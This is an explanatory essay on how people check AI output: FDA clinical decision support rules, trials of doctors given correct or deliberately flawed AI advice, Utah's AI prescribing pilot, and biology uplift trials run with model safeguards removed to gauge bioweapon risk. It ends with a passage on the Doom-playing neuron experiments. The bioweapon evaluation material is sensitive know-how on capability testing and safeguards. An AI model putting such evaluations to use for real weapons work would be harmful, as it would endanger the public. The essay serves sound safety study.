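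In 2022 the FDA read the third condition narrowly. Its officials explained in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), that a program failed this condition if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or raised a time-critical alarm. Their reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. They argued that doctors are more likely to accept a suggestion when it is the only one than when they see a list of options, and that a doctor in a hurry has no time to consider alternatives. An FDA graphic from this period, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists risk scores and probabilities of disease among the outputs that make a program a device. Until then, developers had mostly understood "recommendation" more broadly, according to the law firm Covington in *5 key takeaways from FDA's final guidance* (2022).

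The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. A program that gives a single answer still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the law against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions (a policy known as enforcement discretion). The FDA also now considers time pressure only under the fourth condition, to judge whether the doctor has time to review the basis for the advice.

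Software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device, so the FDA could start regulating it again without new legislation. The legal difference between this software and exempted software matters little to the patient, because both reach the doctor without FDA review.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much changed. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency kept many of its policies and concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The change is large for risk scores,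 at least. In 2022 they were a standard example of what the FDA regulated, and many can now be sold without its review.

The FDA has not updated its reasoning to account for this change. In its 2026 passage on automation bias, the agency repeats the argument about urgency but leaves out the one about single answers. At the town hall, officials offered no evidence that doctors had become better at questioning a single answer.

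The requirement that only one option be appropriate also poses a difficulty. In one of the FDA's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But the program itself estimates how probable they are. If it wrongly rates the correct diagnosis as highly improbable, it will omit that diagnosis when the doctor most needs to see it.

### One heart-risk model sold in four ways

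The FDA's first example of enforcement discretion is a program that predicts cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose a company trains one model on these data to estimate the risk over the next ten years or the next day, then builds four products around it.

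| Product | Under the 2022 guidance | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees a ranked list of preventive treatments, with the reasons for each | Not a device | Not a device |
| A doctor sees one ten-year risk score, with the reasons for it | Regulated device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| A doctor gets an urgent alarm that the patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours | Regulated device | Regulated device |
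| A patient gets a risk score and treatment advice in an app | Regulated device | Regulated device |

The list is exempt because the doctor has several options and time to check them. The alarm fails the fourth condition because the doctor has to act before there is time to examine its basis. Whether there is enough time depends on the decision, not just the number of hours, and the FDA has said some software warning of harm within a day could still pass. The app fails the third condition because its user is not a health professional. The FDA leaves some patient software alone under other policies, such as software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

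If the company added a heart monitor's waveform to the model's inputs, all four products would fail the first condition and therefore be regulated devices.

The FDA therefore regulates more strictly where human review is weaker. This is sensible, but the company could use the same trained model, with the same flaws, in all four products. Leaving the first two unexamined is safe only if doctors with enough time and information notice when the model is wrong.

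### Why exempt anything?

The Federation of American Hospitals, in comments to the FDA (FAH (2020)), describes the exemption as Congress's way of preventing over-regulation of fast-changing technology that could improve care. Many of the exempt functions are modest, such as warning that a patient with asthma should not get a certain type of beta blocker, or reminding a doctor that a cancer screening is due. A textbook or a colleague could give the same advice without regulatory approval.

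Regulation also has drawbacks for patients. A company that must prepare an FDA submission will charge more for its software or release it later, and a small one may give up. Until the software is released, doctors have to work without the warning about beta blockers, and some will forget. The exemption also leaves the FDA more time for software that reads scans or raises alarms, whose mistakes are harder for a doctor to catch.

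This argument is very strong for the beta-blocker warning, which any doctor can check in seconds. It is weaker for a model that combines dozens of variables into a score, because a doctor can read how the developers built the model and still not know whether the score is right for a particular patient.

### Trials of doctors with and without AI

Doctors, like bank clerks, can accept the software's wrong answers or overrule its right ones, and researchers have found both.

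In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because they had to write their own prompts, while the researchers wrote careful ones when they tested it alone.

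The same group got a better result in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which tested decisions about treatment and further care. Among 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. There was therefore no sign that the doctors' judgement added anything to GPT-4's answers.

Neither trial shows what happens when the advice is bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes an experiment in Pakistan that tested this. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours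 of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the fourth condition in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

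| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI predictions with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI predictions | −11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased AI predictions with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not reliably protect the clinicians from the biased model. The clinicians were still much less accurate than with no AI, and the small improvement from explanations could be due to chance. This AI read chest X-rays, so it would not qualify for the exemption, and its explanations were highlighted areas of the image. A doctor might do better with a guideline or a study to check against. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether an explanation helps before treating it as a safeguard.

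Results from actual clinics are more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that monitored their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool, though the researchers found no significant difference in patient outcomes. Here the AI checked a clinician who had already formed a view, whereas the exemption assumes that the doctor will check the AI.

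All of these trials used models that are now well behind the best. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for a stronger system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. It coordinates several AI agents that work as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The test, which Microsoft researchers first described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary, and a separate model reveals further findings only on request. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on these cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

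Microsoft's earlier version of the study was less fair to the doctors. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that its 21 doctors had restricted access to textbooks and could not consult colleagues. In the new study, doctors without reference materials got only 22% of the hard cases right, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Textbooks and internet searches added 14 percentage points, and a hospital's specialists, who usually handle such cases, might have added more.

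Microsoft compared AI with doctors but did not measure how well doctors do when they use the AI, which the exemption depends on. The system got 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If a doctor reviewing its answers corrected 8 of those 17 and wrongly reversed 2 of the 83 correct ones, the pair would get 89 right, better than either alone. If the doctor corrected 4 but wrongly reversed 10, the total would fall to 77. These figures are invented, but both outcomes are possible given Microsoft's results. The company plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). That study would be most useful here if it recorded what doctors decided before and after they saw the AI's answer.

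The FDA could require companies that rely on the exemption to test whether doctors catch errors planted in the software's recommendations. These tests would cost much less than a full clinical trial, and the FDA could excuse simple tools such as the beta-blocker warning.

### Utah's acne pilot

In Utah, an AI now issues prescriptions, and the doctor's role shrinks as the programme goes on. The company Nolla Health offers adults in the state topical acne treatments through an app, without an office visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. There are three stages:

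- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
- In a second stage covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
- After that, a physician checks a sample of the prescriptions once a week.

The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that it can improve access to care. He says that about one in three Americans live where health care is hard to get, and that the app can provide treatment in minutes to people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without. The company also hopes to free dermatologists for more serious cases, including patients at risk of skin cancer.

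The physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient only in the first stage, which is too short to reveal uncommon errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 in every 100 patients, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through the first 100 without one. The weekly check is even less likely to catch errors. If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong and the physician looks at 20 a week, there is about an 18% chance that a given week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription, and the physician must then recognise it.

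Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before choosing a treatment, some of the agreement may be automation bias.

The stronger safeguard is probably the limit on what the AI can do. It can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance and cannot prescribe oral medication, and the pilot does not cover severe acne. Because these limits do not depend on anyone's attention, they do not weaken as the number of patients grows. They do not help a patient whose rash is not acne, since every treatment on the list would be wrong.

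Nolla cannot rely on the federal exemption for decision support software. The AI analyses photographs of the patient's face, which fails the first condition, and after the first stage it prescribes to patients without a professional's review, which fails the third and fourth. Utah has approved Nolla, but Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. She asked whether the app is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review and, if so, whether it received permission before the launch.

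The first stage could still produce the evidence that most exempt software lacks. For each of the 100 patients, a second physician could choose a treatment without seeing the AI's suggestion. Before removing the approval step, Nolla and the state could compare that choice with the AI's prescription and with what the approving physician signed, to find out how many of the AI's mistakes the approving physician caught.

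## Biology trials that test a person and a chatbot together

In banks and clinics, the person working with an AI system is there to catch its mistakes, but in some tests for dangerous capabilities the person stands in for somebody who might misuse it. AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help people with little training to make a biological weapon. To find out how dangerous that combination is, researchers have to test the person and the chatbot together, because the chatbot cannot do the laboratory work and the person may not know what to ask it or when its answer is wrong.

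Such a test is called an uplift trial. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The word implies that AI helps, which the evidence does not always support, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.

### Why test the person as well as the model

Giving the model a quiz is much cheaper, and models do very well on quizzes. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. This makes quizzes less useful, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in current biology tests are no longer informative.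 *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, describes uplift trials as a harder alternative that can come closer to measuring the real risk.

A model's quiz score can also overestimate the danger if novices cannot get the model's knowledge out of it or use it, or underestimate the danger if a skilled person supplies what the model lacks.

### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit people with similar experience and randomly assign them to two groups, so that any difference in ability between the groups is due to chance. Both groups get the same task. The control group may use the internet, and the other group may use both the internet and AI. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI.

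The control group needs internet access because a would-be attacker already has it. Anthropic, which has run several of these trials, argues for measuring AI's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative.

Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. Researchers report the effect in three ways:

- the difference, p₁ − p₀
- the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀
- the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with AI, p₁ / (1 − p₁), by the odds without it, p₀ / (1 − p₀)

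If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the difference is 10 percentage points, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.25. Each estimate should come with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

### The first trials were small

OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in January 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but later trials still used the internet as the comparison.

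In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The groups had only 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), so one unusually good participant can noticeably raise the average. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

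### Eight weeks at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

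The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did, as did 5 of 76 in the control group. The other results were mostly better for the AI group. In the task of growing cells, the AI group had a success rate of 69%, compared with 55% for the control group, and succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the control group.

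These results are inconclusive. The gap in cell growing narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it only among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main measure proved uninformative.

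Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells or a steady hand look like. The AI group became less convinced that the models were helping between weeks two and eight, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### Why 153 people were too few

Of the novices with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) finished, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The completion rate was therefore about a fifth lower with AI (risk ratio 0.79), but the ratio would have been 1.23 if one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the control group.

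The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, about 10 of the 77 people in the AI group would finish on average. But if 5 people in the control group finished, 13 in the AI group would have to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. The trial would therefore typically have found no significant effect even if AI doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, and a 73% chance for an odds ratio of 3.

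The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, or about 14 and 31 people. At those rates, 153 participants would have been plenty. Subject experts and skilled forecasters also underestimated how hard the tasks would be for beginners, predicting 12% and 27%.

### The same models on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI.

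Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a big improvement, and the interval is well above 1.

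Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| AI models | Several, from mid-2025 | Several, mostly from the same period |
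| Safeguards | Safety filters off | On |
| Practice with AI | Four hours of training | Some had earlier experience |
| Success | Completing three laboratory tasks | Correct answers and designs |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |

The most likely explanation for the contrast is that the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues' trial ended once participants gave an answer, while participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to carry out the work by hand for weeks. Better AI does not explain the contrast, because participants in both trials could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards do not explain it either, because they were left on in the trial with the larger effect.

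Both results can be right. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a good plan from 5% to 17%, but only one in ten people with a good plan can carry it out. The share who finish then more than triples, from 0.5% to 1.7%. But two groups of 77 would usually have at most one finisher each, too few to show the increase.

The measured uplift also depends on what the control group is given. In one set, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper on which the problem was based. The control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so there was no sign of uplift. Mistakes in the instructions make this set less reliable than the others, but it suggests that much of AI's value to a novice may be in finding the right source.

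### When the person makes the result worse

On most of the sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best AI model working alone did better than novices using AI. On one general biology set, the model scored 0.61 and the novices with AI scored 0.42. Novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. They had much less knowledge to draw on than the model they were correcting, so this finding is not a reason for a bank clerk to defer to AI.

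The reverse happened on a set of very difficult exam questions, where novices with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. A developer who tests only the model, or only the person and model together, can therefore miss whichever is more capable.

In the laboratory, the models were part of the problem too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They looked at a planning step that needs only a computer and that the models should have been good at. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, but many of them had requested several wrong materials along with the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded at the bench.

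This changes the estimate of how hard the manual work was. Twelve successes out of 56 is a rate of 21%, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the higher rate may not apply to everyone. Still, it weakens the idea that poor manual skill keeps novices from being dangerous. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity professionals rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard.

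Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect more uplift in future trials. That seems likely, but nobody has yet repeated the eight-week trial with the newer models.

### Experts, and people who are good at using AI

Trained biologists may be better people to test than novices. There are far fewer of them, but they need less help to become dangerous and can spot more of the model's errors. No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work.

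Anthropic has tested biologists at a computer. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic gave people with doctorate-level training 16 hours to write a laboratory plan, and graders checked it for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole plan fail. The results were:

- With Claude Opus 4.5, ten people averaged 5.6 critical errors.
- With Claude Opus 4.6, ten people averaged 6.6.
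- With Claude Mythos Preview, twelve people averaged 4.3.
- Mythos Preview working alone with tools averaged 4.0 over five attempts.

The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. The newer Opus model apparently did worse than the older one, but this probably has little to do with the models, since the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The biologists did not measurably improve on what Mythos Preview produced alone.

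That might be because biologists are not necessarily good at using AI. To test Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in language models and asked each team to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

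This exercise had no control group, so it does not measure uplift, but it suggests that a trial with four hours of training, like Hong and colleagues', may underestimate what a determined user could achieve. In their trial, though, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough. Anthropic's testers saw that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others built their plans on those errors.

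### From a trial to a decision about safeguards

A developer has to decide from an interval whether to add stronger safeguards. Let T be the uplift at which it would add them. If the whole interval lies above T, the developer should add them. If the whole interval lies below T, the trial supports not adding them. If T lies inside the interval, the trial is inconclusive, and the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

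In the laboratory trial, the interval for completion ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That result would pass with a limit of 3 but fail with a limit of 2, even though the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to call a model safe.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had decided that a model needs stricter protection, called AI Safety Level 3, if it substantially helps people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) states that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave this much help, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues name the planning trials as one factor in that decision. Those trials had groups of only 8 to 10 people, so this was a sensible way to treat the uncertainty.

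Anthropic's decisions now depend less on the trials. Before testing Mythos Preview, the company had set a mark for notable capability in the laboratory-plan trial, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors. Participants averaged 4.3, far too many to meet it. But the company also considered expert opinions and automated tests, found it hard to be confident either way, and applied strong filters anyway. It has treated later models the same way. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, the company adds that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the assessment.

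Anthropic now uses trials with people more for judging a higher threshold, which concerns new weapons far worse than known ones. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Ten people are very few for this conclusion, because even if 1 in 20 such biologists could produce a workable plan, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten would do so.

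One objection to these trials is that developers test something the public cannot buy. Anthropic ran its trials on versions with the safeguards removed. Since June 2026 it has sold the same model as Claude Fable 5, which has biology filters and is for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them and is for a few trusted partners. A trial without filters overstates what most customers can do, but a developer needs it to know how much depends on the filters. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards on the public models of 2025. This doesn't show that they defeated the safeguards, since some may never have triggered one, but it is a reason not to assume that filters work.

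It is also becoming harder to use the internet as a comparison. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to keep their control group free of AI. If a developer compared each new model with the internet of the day, including its AI features, each release might add only a little, and no trial would measure the total increase over several years. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

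Some researchers doubt that trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot with ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, recommends describing how AI changes what people do instead of seeking statistical power. It argues that regulators do not currently need a single unambiguous answer. Developers do need one when they release a model, so they still need numbers. But Rodriguez and colleagues discovered from the detailed records that the models had given bad advice, which the completion rates could not have shown.

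Large trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Developers released newer models, including GPT-5, while the participants were still at work. Researchers could give the novices' old questions to each new model to check whether the advice has improved, which would cost much less than another trial. But a novice who gets a better first answer will ask a different second question, so researchers still need novices to find out what those later questions would be.

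## Which part of the machine learns when human neurons play Doom

A biological computer sends electrical signals to living neurons and reads their firing as output. It also depends on ordinary software, some of which learns, so researchers can't tell from a rising game score what the neurons contributed. To find out, they can apply the logic of an uplift trial.

The best-known biological computer is the CL1, made by the Australian company Cortical Labs. Technicians turn blood or skin cells into stem cells, grow neurons from them and place the neurons on a chip with about 60 usable electrodes. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, a built-in life-support system can keep the neurons alive for up to six months. The CL1 uses neural cultures, which grow in a flat layer, rather than organoids, which are three-dimensional clusters.

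Sources disagree about how many neurons a CL1 contains. For the same rack of 20 units in Singapore, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 neurons per unit, or 4 million in all, while Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) gives a total that works out to about 800,000 per unit. Scientific American gives 200,000 for the Doom demonstration and says a unit can house 800,000, so the higher figure may be a unit's capacity.

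Cortical Labs became widely known for an earlier experiment with Pong. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues reported that human and mouse neurons improved at the game when they received feedback, and that cultures which received the game's signals without feedback did not. Other scientists objected to the word "sentience". Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, now warns against anthropomorphising the cells and told Scientific American that a culture is less complex than an insect. In the later experiments, learning only means that performance improves with experience, so they can be studied without settling whether the cells are sentient.

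### From the game to the neurons and back

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had connected the neurons to the game after the company organised a hackathon with Stanford University. The system repeats the following steps.

| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Game state | The game supplies the screen image and the distances to nearby walls | Ordinary computer |
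| 2. Encoder | A small neural network chooses which electrodes to use and the strength and frequency of the pulses | Ordinary computer |
| 3. Stimulation | The CL1 delivers the pulses | CL1 electronics |
| 4. Response | The neurons fire | Living cells |
| 5. Spike counts | The CL1 detects the firings, called spikes, and counts them | CL1 electronics |
| 6. Decoder | Software turns the counts into a choice of action | Ordinary computer |
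| 7. Action | The character moves, turns or shoots, and the software calculates a reward | Ordinary computer |
| 8. Feedback | The software turns the reward into further pulses, which the CL1 delivers | Both |

Only the fourth step takes place in living cells. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The comment describes where the programs run and does not settle whether the neurons' response to the pulses is a kind of computation.

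The feedback in the last step is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that neural systems are driven to predict their surroundings. The neurons receive a predictable signal after a good move and random pulses after a bad one. If Friston is right, the cells will change their connections in ways that make the random pulses rarer, which requires playing better.

The equipment in such experiments has to deliver the same pulses every time. Otherwise, a change in the neurons' response might come from the electronics. In *CL API*, Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) report that the CL1 starts a pulse within about 80 to 120 microseconds of a command if the electrode is idle. They prioritize repeating a pulse exactly over hitting a precise strength. They do not promise that the neurons will respond the same way each time.

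### How the software learns

Cole trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the ones that lead to more reward more likely. He used a common method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its loop, as set out in DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, has four parts:

1. The program plays for a while (2,048 steps by default) and records its actions and rewards.
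2. It estimates the advantage, A, of each action, which is how much better things went than it had expected.
3. It changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.
4. It limits the size of each change, so that a few lucky moments do not spoil a policy that works.

The limit works as follows. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO tries to maximise the average of

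min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" means that any r below 0.8 counts as 0.8 and any r above 1.2 counts as 1.2. If the program chose an action with a probability of 10% and the result was good, PPO gains nothing by raising that probability above 12% in the same round.

Programmers normally train a neural network by tracing an error back through every calculation that produced it. They cannot trace it through living cells, because nobody has a formula for how the cells will respond. Cole avoided the problem by treating the stimulation as an action. The encoder tries various pulses, and PPO makes the ones that were followed by good results more likely, so the encoder can learn to use the neurons without a model of what happens inside them.

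### Is the software the real player?

In the notes to *doom-neuron*, Cole warned that a decoder can start "becoming a policy head", meaning that it plays the game itself. He was writing about an optional decoder with an extra layer, which he had tested on random spikes from a simulator, but Buntz applied the warning to the demonstration. A decoder with an extra layer can do fairly well without any useful signal from the neurons by learning a fixed habit, such as always walking forward and shooting, which will hit enemies in a crowded corridor.

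For the footage in the video, Cole used a simpler decoder that multiplies each spike count by a weight and adds up the results. It has no constant term, so if no neurons fire, every action gets the same score whatever is on the screen. He also built in an ablation test, which replaces the real spike counts with random numbers or zeros to see how much the result depends on them. Cole reports that the system learned nothing with either replacement.

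This is good evidence that the decoder was not playing alone, but much weaker evidence that the neurons learned. The encoder could have done the learning and used the neurons only to pass signals to the decoder. Suppose a pulse at one electrode always makes a certain group of neurons fire, and a pulse at another electrode always makes a different group fire. The encoder could learn to use the first electrode when an enemy is ahead, and the decoder could learn that spikes from the first group mean "shoot". The character would then play better even though the neurons had not changed, and replacing their spikes with noise would still ruin its play.

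Cole replies that earlier feedback changes the neurons, so the same pulses produce different spikes later in training. He also froze the encoder, so that it could no longer learn, and saw the reward keep rising. That is the right kind of test, but he gives no figures and does not say whether he also froze the decoder. The decoder keeps learning by default, so it could have produced the improvement.

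Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together did better than the algorithm on its own. This is only impressive if the algorithm on its own received information about the game and chose its actions directly. If "on its own" means Cole's pipeline with the spikes removed, the algorithm had no information about the game and was bound to do worse. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* raises the possibility that the AI would have played better without the neurons. Cole could test this by letting the encoder's network control the character directly.

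Nobody in this dispute thinks the character plays well. It dies often, and in Cortical Labs' own video, the company's Alon Loeffler compares it to a beginner.

### A rerun without neurons

The magazine *R&D World* ran Cole's ablations itself. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 runs on a powerful graphics processor, using 15 random seeds, and 150 on a laptop. A seed is a number that fixes the program's random starting point. A run passed if its reward was above −600, and the lowest possible reward was −1,000.

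| Signal to the decoder | Main runs that passed | Best reward in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| Zero | 8% | −380 |

The character never killed an enemy in any of them, so a better reward mostly meant it had survived longer. The laptop runs showed the same pattern, and one with the intact signal reached +160.

The apparently large difference comes from a number of independent trials closer to 15 per setting than to 150. Each run was a single episode of play, and the software played ten in a row from each seed. Runs from the same seed were not independent, because some seeds improved quickly and others never did under any setting.

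*R&D World* had no living neurons, so its "intact" signal came from software. Buntz acknowledges that such a test cannot show that neurons learn. His narrower conclusion, that the structure of the signal matters, is also doubtful. According to Cortical Labs' documentation, the simulator produces synthetic random spikes unless the user supplies a recording or another source, and Cole also describes its spikes as random. If Buntz used the default, the intact signal contained no more information about the game than the noise that replaced it. The gap between 27% and 7% would then need another explanation, possibly that the two kinds of noise have different statistics. Spike counts are whole numbers and the replacement values are fractions between 0 and 1, which could affect how widely the program explores.

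### A simpler game with the software frozen

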